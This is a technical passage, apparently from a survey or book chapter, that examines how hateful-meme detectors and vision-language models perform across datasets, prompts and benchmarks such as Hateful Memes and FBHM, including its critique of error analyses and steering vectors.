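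After training on 1,997 memes from 4chan, UNITER reached an AUROC of 0.99 and a recall of 93% on 400 others. These scores are suspiciously high, since people often disagree about whether a meme is hateful. Users of the board repost the same caricatures in many variants, so the training and test memes probably shared many characters. The model may have learned to recognize those characters without learning much about hate.

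Jennifer and colleagues conclude that Facebook's dataset does not represent real memes well. One likely reason is that Facebook had removed memes containing slurs, which left the model without some of the plainest signs of hate on 4chan.

In another experiment, they trained a group of VisualBERT models on hateful memes from 4chan and harmless memes from Facebook, then tested them on Facebook's memes. When the 4chan memes contained text, AUROC was 0.85, higher than the 0.78 they report after training on Facebook's memes alone. This is hard to explain, because the models could have separated the two training groups just by recognizing which site each meme came from, and that would not have helped on a test set from a single site. The result suggests that transfer may work better in one direction than the other, but it needs repeating.

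### How to read a cross-dataset test

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one collection and test it on another. For comparison, they also need the same detector's score when trained on the second collection, because some collections are harder than others. In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) tested every combination of three datasets: HarMeme, Hateful Memes and MAMI (10,000 memes labelled for misogyny). These are the macro-F1 scores for UNITER.

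| Trained on | Tested on HarMeme | Tested on MAMI | Tested on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| MAMI | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Hateful Memes | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The model trained on Hateful Memes scored 0.54 on MAMI, 31 points below the 0.85 reached by a model trained on MAMI. It scored 0.64 on Hateful Memes, but the 10-point difference between its two scores understates the loss because MAMI is an easier dataset.

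Even with the right comparison, the test doesn't identify the cause of the gap. Moving from Hateful Memes to MAMI changes the pictures, the topics, the source of the text and the labelling rule, which goes from hate against any protected group to misogyny. In the earlier notation, P(x) and P(y|x) change together, and often P(y) does too. A detector may fail because it misinterprets the new memes or because it still applies the old labelling rule. To separate these causes, researchers would have to relabel some of the test memes under the rule used for training.

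Aggarwal and colleagues isolated the role of text by training BERT on about 107,000 text posts from nine hate speech datasets and giving it only the memes' text. Its average F1 across the three meme datasets was 0.51. The meme detectors averaged between 0.47 and 0.55 outside their own training set, even though the researchers counted the better of two training sets for each. Mostly knowledge about text therefore seems to carry over between datasets. That makes OCR noise more damaging, since it corrupts the part of the meme that detectors handle best on unfamiliar data.

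### Newer detectors in 2026

Newer detectors still have this problem. In 2026, Sharma and Patil reported training four detectors on PrideMM, a dataset about the LGBTQ+ movement, and testing them on Hateful Memes. Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2024), in *MemeCLIP*, built PrideMM from 5,063 memes, posters and infographics posted on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. The table shows the detectors' accuracy. The scores for training on Hateful Memes itself, and the PrideMM score for ISSUES, come from *MemeTAG* (Sharma and Patil, 2026).

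| Detector | Trained and tested on PrideMM | Trained on PrideMM, tested on Hateful Memes | Trained and tested on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSUES | 75.3% | 58.0% | 70.8% |
| MemeCLIP | 75.1% | 57.8% | 72.7% |
| HarMDetect | 73.5% | 54.6% | 61.2% |
| MemePIVOT | 76.9% | 61.1% | |

Guessing would give 50% on the benchmark's balanced test set. MemePIVOT, which Sharma and Patil designed to detect small decisive details, did best but still lost almost 16 points. HarMDetect had the largest drop, 19 points from its PrideMM score, but less than 7 of those points reflect the change of training set, because it reaches only 61.2% even when trained on Hateful Memes. For MemeCLIP, the change of training set accounts for 15 points.

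The four detectors' AUROCs on Hateful Memes ranged from 0.586 to 0.629. The original CLIP scored 0.633 on the benchmark's development set with two prompts and no labelled memes. Training on more than 4,000 labelled memes about one subject seems to have given the detectors no advantage on memes about other subjects.

The annotation rules suggest that PrideMM and Hateful Memes define hate differently, although Sharma and Patil describe the test as keeping the same definition while changing the data. For PrideMM, Shah and colleagues counted hate with no specific target and hate aimed at organizations such as the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A. These two categories make up 43% of PrideMM's hateful images. Facebook's rule for Hateful Memes requires an attack on people for a characteristic such as race or religion, so many of these images would presumably count as harmless under it. Some of the detectors'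 errors on Hateful Memes may be correct under PrideMM's rule.

### Whether fine-tuning cures domain shift

Fine-tuning can help greatly when the labelled examples resemble the memes a detector will classify, and UNITER's improvement on 4chan is an extreme case. Some of what a model learns this way may be useless on other data. For example, Kirk and colleagues note that the winner of Facebook's competition exploited a statistical bias left by the way the dataset was made.

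Fine-tuning on one meme dataset can make a model worse on another. Mei and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B with their two-stage method on Hateful Memes and tested it on HarMeme. The classifier they had trained on top of the model scored an AUROC of 0.579, below the off-the-shelf model's zero-shot score of 0.648. They then kept the same weights but replaced the classifier with a lookup, which found the memes in HarMeme's labelled training set most similar to each test meme and took a vote among their labels, weighted by similarity. AUROC rose to 0.888, not far below the 0.932 of a model trained on HarMeme itself.

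The lookup was less effective in the other direction. A model trained on HarMeme reached 0.771 on Hateful Memes with the lookup, compared with 0.911 after training on Hateful Memes. Benign confounders may be part of the reason, because a meme's closest match in Hateful Memes can have the opposite label.

Broader training data is another possible remedy. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that text hate speech detectors also commonly transfer poorly between datasets, and introduces about 67,000 synthetic training samples covering 34 target groups. A language model trained on these samples reached an F1 of 89.8% on a benchmark of machine-written hate speech, but 70.9% on HateXplain, which contains posts written by people. The difference may arise because the synthetic data resembles the first benchmark more.

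A moderation team can use the lookup on a new kind of meme without retraining. But the lookup needs labelled examples of that kind, about 3,000 in the HarMeme test, so somebody still has to notice the new memes and label them first.

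## Five open vision-language models under eight prompts

A moderator using CLIP can only reword two short labels, but can give a vision-language model the whole written rule and get an answer in words. In *Exploring the Limits of Zero Shot Vision Language Models*, Rizwan and colleagues tested this approach on hateful memes, using five open models, four datasets and eight prompts. They released the study in February 2024 and published it in June 2025 at ICWSM, a conference on web and social media. The models all date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026. The study is still useful because prompt wording changed the results so much and the team examined the errors closely.

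### From a meme to a label

LLaVA-1.5, the best of the five models, combines an image encoder, a connecting network and a language model, as Qwen3-VL does. The image encoder, which comes from CLIP, shrinks the meme to 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 squares and produces a vector for each square. The connecting network converts these 576 vectors for the language model, which processes them and the written prompt as a single sequence and generates an answer one token at a time. CLIP's zero-shot method represents the whole meme as one vector, so LLaVA is more likely to keep a small detail in a corner. Very small lettering may still be lost when the image is shrunk.

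If *v* is the picture, *q* the prompt and *a*₁ … *a*ₙ the tokens of the answer, the probability of the answer is

P(*a*₁ … *a*ₙ | *v*, *q*) = ∏ₖ P(*a*ₖ | *v*, *q*, *a*₁ … *a*ₖ₋₁)

Each token the model generates depends on the picture, the entire prompt and the tokens before it. Any change to the prompt can therefore change the label, even a change unrelated to the rule. The model also spreads probability over every token in its vocabulary, so it can answer with something other than "hateful" or "not-hateful".

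### What the prompts changed

The eight prompts cover every combination of three choices: whether to define the labels, whether to supply the meme's text, and whether to ask for a short explanation. Rizwan and colleagues took the definitions from the papers that introduced the datasets, so the models received much the same rules as the annotators. They also used the text supplied with each dataset, which for Facebook's benchmark is cleaner than the OCR output a platform would have.

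The other datasets were MAMI, with its misogynistic memes, and two collections labelled for harm, Harm-C on COVID-19 and Harm-P on politics. "Harmful" is a broader label than "hateful", since it covers damage to an organization or to somebody's public image. To rank the combinations of model and prompt, the team averaged macro-F1 over the datasets, weighting each by its size:

average = Σ (macro-F1 on dataset *D* × number of memes in *D*) / total number of memes

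LLaVA-1.5 13B had the highest average, 62.03 out of 100, with a prompt that contained the definition and the text and asked only for a label. When the researchers also requested an explanation, its average fell to 49.57. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 7B had its best result, 60.46, with that same request for an explanation, and scored 35.26 with its worst prompt.

On a balanced dataset, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 50, and assigning every meme the same label gives 33. Asking for an explanation therefore reduced the best model to roughly the level of random guessing. The smaller model's worst score suggests that it gave nearly every meme the same label. Even 62.03 is a modest score, and *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025) reports that zero-shot models of this generation often did worse than smaller models fine-tuned on hateful memes.

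When the larger model had to explain its answers, the prompt's format put the label first. A model that follows this format chooses the label before it writes its reasons, so the reasons can't have led it to a wrong answer. The longer instruction itself must have changed the labels, and perhaps also the number of answers that the researchers could use.

The prompt also affected which model scored best. LLaVA-1.5 13B beat the other four models under seven of the eight prompts, but the smaller LLaVA won by almost 11 points under the eighth.

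Other researchers' results don't establish a reliable way to prompt these models. Yamagishi (2024), in *YYama @ Multimodal Hate Speech Event Detection 2024*, found that simple prompts worked better than detailed ones, while the larger LLaVA did best with the longest prompt that asked only for a label. Van and Wu (2023), in *Detecting and Correcting Hate Speech in Multimodal Memes*, tested a LLaVA model on Facebook's benchmark and found that adding OCR text raised AUROC only from 0.658 to 0.671. They asked for each verdict five times and took the majority, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct for an unsuitable prompt. Studies also use different test procedures, which makes fair comparisons between VLMs impossible, according to *VHELM* (2024), a project that evaluates them under uniform conditions.

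### Choosing a prompt without labelled memes

Zero-shot use is attractive mainly because nobody has to label any memes. But without labelled memes, a moderation team can't tell which of eight reasonable-looking prompts will score 62 and which will score 50, and the answers look equally confident under all of them.

The top score overestimates zero-shot performance because Rizwan and colleagues found the best prompt by comparing the answers with thousands of labels, which is a mild form of training even though the model's weights never changed. The average over all eight prompts is a fairer estimate for a team that picks a prompt without testing it, and such a team could realistically get the lowest score.

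Rizwan and colleagues expected the top combinations to generalize because they had averaged over four datasets. That is plausible, but they chose the best combination and measured its performance on the same memes. A stricter test would choose the prompt on three datasets and report its score on the fourth. Because of the weighting, a prompt can also rank high overall while doing badly on a small dataset, and a platform's own memes may be more like the small one.

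Labelling a small set of memes would help. With 200 memes, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 62% is about 7 points either way. A sample that size is usually enough to reject a prompt that performs no better than chance, but far too small to separate 62.03% from 60.46%. The team would also have to repeat the check when it changed models, because asking for an explanation hurt one LLaVA model and worked well for the other. The language of the prompt can also matter.

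### Answers that fit neither label

Some of the models often failed to give a usable answer. Hugging Face's IDEFICS labelled one meme both misogynistic and not misogynistic and gave reasons for each. One version of InstructBLIP replied that it was "not possible to determine" whether a picture of a man eating a banana was hateful. Another described a meme as not harmful, "but it is not harmless." The InstructBLIP models gave so many ambiguous answers that Rizwan and colleagues wrote a separate program to extract their labels.

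The team left a combination of model and prompt out of its ranking if fewer than 90% of the answers were usable. This avoids scoring a model on only the few memes it answered properly, but it also means the ranking omits some of the worst combinations. A platform still has to handle posts for which the model gives unusable answers. If it lets them through, it will miss some hateful memes, and if it sends them to human reviewers, it will need more reviewers.

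A more recent study shows how much it can matter how results are counted. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a book chapter from August 2026, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues tested four models on 500 memes from Facebook's development set, half of them hateful. The models, released in 2023 and 2024, were already old by then. Each one judged the memes with instructions alone and again with three labelled examples in the prompt. In the table, recall on harmless memes is the share of them that the model correctly judged harmless.

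| Model | Examples in the prompt | Precision, hateful | Recall, hateful | Recall, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | None | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-7B | Three | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2-7B | Three | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Three | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
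| GPT-4o mini | Three | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The precision and recall figures for Claude 3 Haiku without examples don't account for all 500 memes. They imply that it labelled about 157 memes hateful and about 206 harmless, with a precision of 0.62 on the harmless class. Unless the table contains an error, about 140 memes received neither label. The same calculation leaves about 75 memes unlabelled for LLaVA-7B with examples. The other six rows are consistent with a label for every meme.

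Without examples, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy was 44% if those 140 answers count as errors and 61% if they are left out. With three examples, it labelled everything and reached about 56%. The examples therefore either raised accuracy by 12 points or lowered it by 4, depending on how the unusable answers are counted, which Chowdhury and colleagues do not discuss. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the number of unusable answers and a score that counts them as errors.

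All four models missed many hateful memes. GPT-4o mini, the best of them, missed 43% even when given examples. The prompt may have contributed. The version without examples still contained a sample answer to show the format, and that answer called a meme non-hateful because it "appears neutral". Rizwan and colleagues had shown the format for both labels. Showing only one could push a model towards that label, though nobody tested whether it did here.

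### Hiding parts of the meme

To find out which parts of a meme had caused errors, Rizwan and colleagues collected 799 memes that their best combination, LLaVA-1.5 13B with the definition and text, had misclassified. An algorithm divided each meme into 5 to 12 superpixels, regions of neighbouring pixels that look alike. The researchers covered each region in turn with white and had the model classify the meme again. If hiding a region corrected the classification, that region had presumably contributed to the mistake. The method needs only the model's answers, so it would also work on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

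The researchers then looked for patterns by hand.

| Original error | Hiding some region corrected it | Hiding any single region did not |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | People pictured with apes or goats, distorted faces of women, words such as "girlfriend" | Many memes that the researchers themselves considered hateful or harmful |
| False negative | Small lettering, many objects or colours, nudity | A harmless picture and harmless words that together make an insult |

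The memes in the lower right include cheerful women with text about sandwich makers. The model missed the sexism, and hiding regions of the image was unlikely to reveal it, because the insult depends on both the woman and the words, and covering either one makes the meme more innocent. Hiding regions is better at finding a detail that distracted the model than a connection it failed to make.

The prompt also contained the meme's text, which weakens the evidence about individual words. Covering "girlfriend" in the picture would leave the word in the prompt, and the researchers don't describe removing it there. The correction may have come from hiding something else in the same region.

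Some corrections could also be accidental. If a white patch had a 5% chance of flipping an uncertain verdict, whatever it covered, then testing ten regions would flip about 40% of such verdicts at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The researchers could have estimated the rate of accidental flips by hiding regions in correctly classified memes and counting how often the verdict became wrong, but they applied the method only to errors.

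#### When the dataset may be wrong

The upper right of the table covers memes that are labeled harmless but that the model classified as hateful. Rizwan and colleagues judged a major portion of those from Facebook's benchmark to be hateful, and reached similar conclusions about the other datasets. If they are right, the model is better than its score suggests, and part of its apparent over-moderation comes from wrong labels in the benchmark.

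Some labels are probably wrong, since Facebook's annotators agreed only moderately with each other. But the researchers knew the model's answers when they reviewed the memes, and they don't report how many labels they would change. They also treat the model's consistency when content was hidden as support for their view, although a model with a strong bias would be just as consistent. Their list of common targets includes politicians, with Trump and Hitler the most frequent. Many insults to politicians are harmless under Facebook's rule, so some of the labels they dispute may be correct. New annotators who had seen neither the labels nor the model's answers could resolve much of this uncertainty.

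#### Sorting the errors automatically

The researchers also tried to find the types of error without reading every meme. They used CLIP to turn the misclassified memes and their text into vectors, then had a program group similar ones and list typical words for each group. Several groups resembled the patterns in the table, including a group of missed memes from Facebook's benchmark with words such as "sandwich" and "dishwater". Neither group of missed memes from the two Harm datasets fully matched any of them, so the abstract's claim that the errors can be "neatly arranged" is too strong.

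The groups also don't reliably show what causes the errors. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that words such as "coronavirus" and "quarantine" may confuse the model, because they turned up among the false positives from the Harm datasets. But one of those datasets consists of memes about COVID-19, so the same words are probably common among the memes the model judged correctly.

### Correct labels with wrong reasons

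A model can also get the label right while misunderstanding the meme. Chowdhury and colleagues asked the models for a short justification with every label, and they give two examples of this problem. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but its justification cited the harmless opening of the text and ignored the part that compared the scene to a shooting range. LLaVA-7B correctly flagged a meme that attacked feminists, but its justification relied on a phrase that wasn't in the meme. An accuracy score counts both as successes. A moderator who relied on these justifications would give users a plainly false reason for removing their memes, and the users could win an appeal even though the removals were correct.

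The chapter's examples include both false positives and false negatives. LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku flagged a harmless meme that contained the word "Jewish", and both described it as an attack on a religious group. Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2-7B did not flag a meme that put the words "family trip in Mexico" on a picture of a distressed immigrant family. Qwen2-7B identified a border patrol agent and probable immigrants in the picture but did not connect them to the caption, which it treated as ordinary humour. None of the models flagged a meme that mocked a child with cancer, and LLaVA-7B took it for a harmless joke about the man in the picture.

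In another case, labelled examples made the verdict worse. LLaVA-7B identified Nazi soldiers in a joke about the Holocaust and flagged it, but after three unrelated examples it described the same meme as an old black-and-white photograph of people doing nothing hateful. (One sentence in the chapter reverses this order, but the quoted answers support the order given here.) Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that unrepresentative examples can suppress a model's knowledge. This may be true for that meme, but LLaVA-7B's recall on hateful memes was almost the same with and without examples, so the effect was hardly general.

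Only one or two published examples illustrate each type of error, with no count of how often it occurred in the 500 memes. The justifications are also uncertain evidence of how the models reached their verdicts because, as in the earlier study, the format made the models give a label before writing their reasons for it. LLaVA-7B invented a quotation to justify flagging the attack on feminists, but it may have chosen the label because of the meme's actual words.

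An experiment could get closer to an answer by changing the feature that a model's justification mentions and prompting the model again. If the model still flags the harmless meme with "Jewish" changed to "tall" in both the picture and the prompt, the word "Jewish" was probably not the cause.

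## A controlled test of hateful memes by rhetorical device

Ordinary meme collections make it hard to tell why a model fails. If it misses more hate against women than against Muslims, the cause may be the target or the different kinds of jokes people use to mock each group. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark designed to separate these explanations. It adapts each of 500 base memes to ten target groups, for 5,000 memes in all. They cover 25 "functionalities", which are rhetorical devices or formats such as sarcasm, altered lettering and visual metaphor, and a third of the memes are harmless. Models that do reasonably well on Facebook's Hateful Memes score about as well as a coin flip on FBHM.

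### From software testing to memes

In software engineering, functional testing means giving a program chosen inputs and checking its outputs without looking at the code. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this to models that detect hate speech in text. They wrote 18 tests for different expressions of hate and 11 for harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. Most of the sentences came from templates with a slot for the target group.

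Scoring each test separately can reveal problems that an overall score hides. In December 2020, Perspective, a commercial model from Google's Jigsaw unit, classified 76.6% of the HateCheck sentences correctly, but fewer than one in five in the two tests of counterspeech (speech that answers or criticizes hate). A good result on a test is less informative than a bad one, because it shows only that the model lacks one particular weakness.

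FBHM covers images and humour, unlike HateCheck, which covers only text and leaves out humour because its interviewees disagreed about when a joke is hateful. FBHM's functions fall into five families: visual formats, disguised text, composition and visual metaphor, mismatches between tone and meaning, and harmless contrasts such as counterspeech. Four researchers spent about a month studying meme trends, wrote a 40-page guideline and collected some 800 candidate templates. They kept the 500 that all four agreed would work for all the intended targets. Two experts then independently labelled the 500 base memes with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, higher agreement than Facebook's annotators reached.

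### Changing only the target

An example with invented numbers shows why the design matters. Suppose a model catches 90% of crude hateful memes and 50% of ironic ones, whoever the target is. In an ordinary collection, the hateful memes about one group might be 80% crude and 20% ironic, with the proportions reversed for another group. The model would then catch 82% of the first group's memes and 58% of the second's. This 24-point gap comes entirely from the different shares of crude and ironic memes, but it would look like bias against the second group.

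In FBHM, every group gets the same base memes, so the mix of devices is always equal. Let *s*(*b*, *g*) be 1 if the model correctly classifies the version of base meme *b* that targets group *g*, and 0 otherwise. For *n* base memes, the effect of replacing group *g* with group *h* is

effect = (1/*n*) Σ [*s*(*b*, *h*) − *s*(*b*, *g*)]

Each difference is between two memes that are identical except for the target, so the difficulty of the base meme cancels out, and the change of target must have caused any gap. The change may matter in more than one way, since the same joke can be a familiar stereotype about one group and make little sense about another.

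Comparisons between functions are weaker evidence about causes than comparisons between targets, which change one factor at a time. Each base meme has a single function, so memes that use sarcasm and memes that use visual metaphor also differ in picture and joke, and often in the correct label. Bhaskar and colleagues nevertheless describe both comparisons as causal.

FBHM also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests, because its 4,500 test memes are ten versions each of 450 base memes, or about 18 base memes per function. If a model always classified all ten versions of a meme the same way, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 58% would be ±4.6 points, compared with ±1.4 points for 4,500 unrelated memes.

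### Scores no better than guessing

GPT-5-mini scored a macro-F1 of 73.62 on Hateful Memes and 84.80 on the misogynous memes of MAMI, but only 50.23 on FBHM. A version of Qwen3-VL that the researchers had fine-tuned on Hateful Memes scored 74.05 on that dataset and 45.53 on FBHM. These scores need to be compared with what guessing would score.

Of the 4,500 test memes, 3,000 are hateful, so a model that always answers "hateful" has an accuracy of 66.7%. Its F1 is 80 for the hateful class and zero for the harmless class, for a macro-F1 of 40. A fair coin has an F1 of 57.1 for the hateful class and 40.0 for the harmless class, for a macro-F1 of 48.6. A coin weighted to land on "hateful" two thirds of the time has a macro-F1 of 50.0.

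Accuracy and macro-F1 together also reveal how often a model flagged each kind of meme, assuming that all its answers were usable. If *r* is the share of hateful memes it flagged and *f* the share of harmless ones, then on this test set

accuracy = (2*r* + 1 − *f*) / 3

macro-F1 = ½ [4*r* / (2 + 2*r* + *f*) + 2(1 − *f*) / (4 − 2*r* − *f*)]

The last two columns of the table come from solving these equations for each model.

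| System | Hateful Memes, macro-F1 | FBHM, accuracy | FBHM, macro-F1 | Hateful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "hateful" | 32.9 | 66.7% | 40.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Fair coin | 50.0 | 50.0% | 48.6 | 50% | 50% |
| Pixtral | 58.74 | 65.38% | 41.53 | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.33 | 54.78% | 45.99 | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 74.05 | 54.80% | 45.53 | 72% | 80% |
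| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.97 | 56.62% | 52.39 | 65% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62 | 58.38% | 50.23 | 74% | 73% |

Pixtral, an open model from Mistral, has the highest accuracy of the five models, but it is useless here because it flags nearly everything as hateful. GPT-5-mini flags fewer memes, but it flags harmless ones as often as hateful ones, so its verdicts are almost no help in telling the two apart. GPT-4.1-mini is only slightly better. Both GPT models are small and date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

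The comparison of the two Qwen3-VL models doesn't support Bhaskar and colleagues' conclusion that models learn shortcuts specific to their training datasets, such as biases about target groups. The off-the-shelf version already scored 45.99 on FBHM, so fine-tuning on Hateful Memes can't have caused the failure. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on Hateful Memes by almost six points but made no real difference on FBHM, much as training on one meme dataset had often failed to help on another.

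Qwen3-VL did worse than chance on FBHM, flagging a larger share of the harmless memes than of the hateful ones. Random guessing would flag both at the same rate, so something in the dataset must be misleading the model. This is partly by design, because the researchers chose structures that current models consistently get wrong, including hateful memes with friendly words and harmless memes with hostile ones. A model that relies on the tone of the words will do badly on these memes even if tone is a useful clue on an ordinary platform. FBHM is good for finding weaknesses, but its scores don't estimate how often a model would be wrong in practice.

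The prompt may have added to the false positives. It gives Facebook's definition of hate but defines a harmless meme as "an attack which is not hateful and follows social norms", which fits neither counterspeech nor an ordinary joke. The models did much better on Hateful Memes with the same prompt, so the prompt can't be the main explanation. But prompt wording had changed older models' scores by more than ten points, so the test is worth repeating with a better definition.

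### Distorted text, irony and counterspeech

To find common errors, Bhaskar and colleagues used a program to group the misclassified memes by similarity. The models missed some hateful memes because distorted text disguised who or what it was about. Harmless memes with irregular lettering formed one of the largest groups of false positives for every model they examined. The researchers attribute these false positives to distortion that garbles the friendly words but leaves the name of the target group readable. They could test this by giving the models the same memes with clean text.

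Irony also caused errors in both directions. The models missed memes that presented contempt as sympathy, or that stated a decent principle and then negated it. They flagged harmless memes in which mock annoyance or ironic praise appeared next to the name of a group. *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026) found that its eight multimodal models too readily attributed figurative meaning to anything that looked like a meme. Such models may therefore detect that a meme probably isn't literal but still fail to identify its intended meaning.

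Counterspeech is difficult to classify because it often repeats the words it objects to. Philosophers distinguish between using a phrase and mentioning it, as when someone quotes an insult to condemn it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can make this distinction. GPT-4, then one of the best models, flagged 8.9% of expert-written replies to hate as hate speech. Across replies to hate and to misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of those where it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

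Memes seem to be much harder. Even with 32 labelled examples in its prompt, Qwen3-VL correctly classified only about 25% of FBHM's harmless contrasts, the family that contains the counterspeech. One likely reason is that a written reply usually has room for an argument, while a meme may signal disapproval only through a facial expression. Another is that FBHM's counterspeech is sometimes ambiguous. A researcher who later reviewed a sample of the labels judged one of these supposedly harmless memes to be hateful. Flagging counterspeech on a platform is particularly harmful because it can penalize people for defending themselves.

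These patterns explain only a small share of the errors, although Bhaskar and colleagues call them "dominant". GPT-5-mini's scores imply about 1,100 false positives and 780 missed hateful memes. The three groups of false positives listed for the model contain 95 memes, or 9% of its false positives, and the three groups of missed memes contain 120, or 15% of its misses. Each joke appears in up to ten versions, so a group of 40 similar memes may represent only four or five jokes.

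### A repair that leaves the weights unchanged

Bhaskar and colleagues then tried to improve the models using 500 labelled memes, made from 50 base memes that they had kept out of the test set. Their method adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state at every layer. If **h** is the state at layer *l*, the new state is

**h**′ₗ = **h**ₗ + *c* · αₗ · **v**ₗ

The researchers train a vector **v**ₗ and a weight αₗ for each layer, then set the overall strength *c*. The vectors are the same for every meme, and the model's original weights stay frozen. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, this means training about 131,000 numbers, while the fine-tuning method they compared it with trains 29.4 million.

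The idea comes from few-shot prompting. Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *LIVE*, showed that when a prompt contains worked examples, the output of an attention step (the operation in which a model combines information from different parts of its input) can be written as

output = μ · *h*(examples) + (1 − μ) · *h*(query)

Here *h*(query) is the output without examples, and μ is the share of attention that the examples receive. Examples therefore shift the model's internal state, and a trained vector might produce a similar shift without the model having to process them each time. On questions about pictures, 32 examples raised a model's accuracy from 29.3% to 56.2%, and Peng and colleagues' vectors raised it to 58.5%.

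For FBHM, the training has two goals. The steered model should give answers like those of the unsteered model with 32 examples in its prompt, and it should assign high probability to the correct label:

loss = KL(P with examples ‖ P steered) − 0.5 · log P steered(correct label)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Bhaskar and colleagues apply the loss only to the first token of the answer, because that token decides the label. Averaging the loss over the whole answer lowered Qwen3-VL's score from 72.78 to 66.64.

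The table shows macro-F1 for the three off-the-shelf models before and after steering. All the vectors were trained only on FBHM memes.

| Model | FBHM | Hateful Memes | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 46.0 → 72.8 | 68.3 → 69.8 | 78.6 → 77.4 |
| Pixtral | 41.5 → 58.1 | 58.7 → 68.6 | 63.8 → 80.7 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 46.8 → 52.5 | 64.9 → 67.3 | 74.1 → 67.8 |

After steering, Qwen3-VL flagged about 83% of the hateful memes in FBHM, up from 71%, and 38% of the harmless ones, down from 78%. Changing the threshold could not have achieved this, because it moves both shares in the same direction. InternVL-3.5, an open model from the Chinese group OpenGVLab, improved much less and, judging by its scores, still flagged about 86% of the harmless memes.

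Most of Qwen3-VL's gain presumably came from the second term of the loss, which uses the correct labels. Bhaskar and colleagues say that the vectors distil the reasoning that the 32 examples produce, but the model scored only 48.65 with those examples in its prompt, so learning to imitate those responses could hardly have raised its score to 72.78. Training on the second term alone would show whether the examples contributed anything.

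The comparison with fine-tuning is also uncertain. Fine-tuning on the same 500 memes raised Qwen3-VL's score by less than a point, and the researchers conclude that 500 examples are too few. But their vectors learned a great deal from the same 500, so the fine-tuned model may have had too little training rather than too few examples. After the extra fine-tuning, the models that had previously been fine-tuned on Hateful Memes or MAMI scored almost the same as the off-the-shelf model on all three test sets. The researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, but it would also happen if each run had started from the off-the-shelf model.

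### Unused knowledge or familiarity with the test

The steering result may mean that Qwen3-VL could already tell hateful memes from harmless ones and only needed steering to use this ability. There is a good argument for part of this. Dang and Ngo (2026) point out in *One Offset, Many Models* that a constant added to every input contains no information about any particular input. So if the steered model gives two memes different labels, its original weights must have computed the difference between them.

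In a similar experiment in mathematics, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025), trained vectors raised a small model's accuracy on school maths problems from 29% to 80%, compared with 86% after training all its weights. The paper concluded that the model already had the necessary skills, but this depends on its working assumption that a vector can only amplify features a model already has. Dang and Ngo are more cautious, because the vector passes through all the later layers and can change what those layers compute.

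Even if the assumption holds, the vectors could have brought out an understanding of irony, or they could have brought out the ability to recognize a meme format and added a newly learned association between that format and a label.

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) trained models on a few examples from several difficult language tests to see whether their performance would recover. On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples were enough for one model to close the whole gap. The model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples, but the test was predictable. The phrase "more than" or "less than" appeared in a particular place in 35% of the items, and 95% of those items had the same correct answer. Three simple rules were enough to score over 80%.

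FBHM may be predictable in a similar way. The 50 base memes for steering and the 450 for testing cover the same 25 functions, and most functions seem to have only one correct label. The researchers drew 200 test memes for review, spread as evenly as possible over the five families, and the sample contained no harmless memes from the visual formats or visual composition families. The version of Qwen3-VL fine-tuned on Hateful Memes scored 53% on the composition family with examples in the prompt and 92% with steering. If that family is entirely hateful, a model could classify all of its memes correctly by flagging anything with such a layout.

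Scores on the other datasets also suggest that steering did not give Qwen3-VL a better general understanding of how picture and text combine. Such an understanding should have improved its score on Hateful Memes too, but it gained only 1.5 points there and lost about one on MAMI. Pixtral improved much more on both, but it had strongly favoured one label before steering, and putting examples in its prompt produced much of the same gain. Steering may therefore mainly have corrected that bias.

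These figures may also overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the strength *c* separately for each dataset, using labelled memes from that dataset. A platform would have to use one setting for a mixed stream of posts, or first identify the kind of meme. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering can have no effect on some inputs or worsen the results, and that vectors often work less well when the prompt changes.

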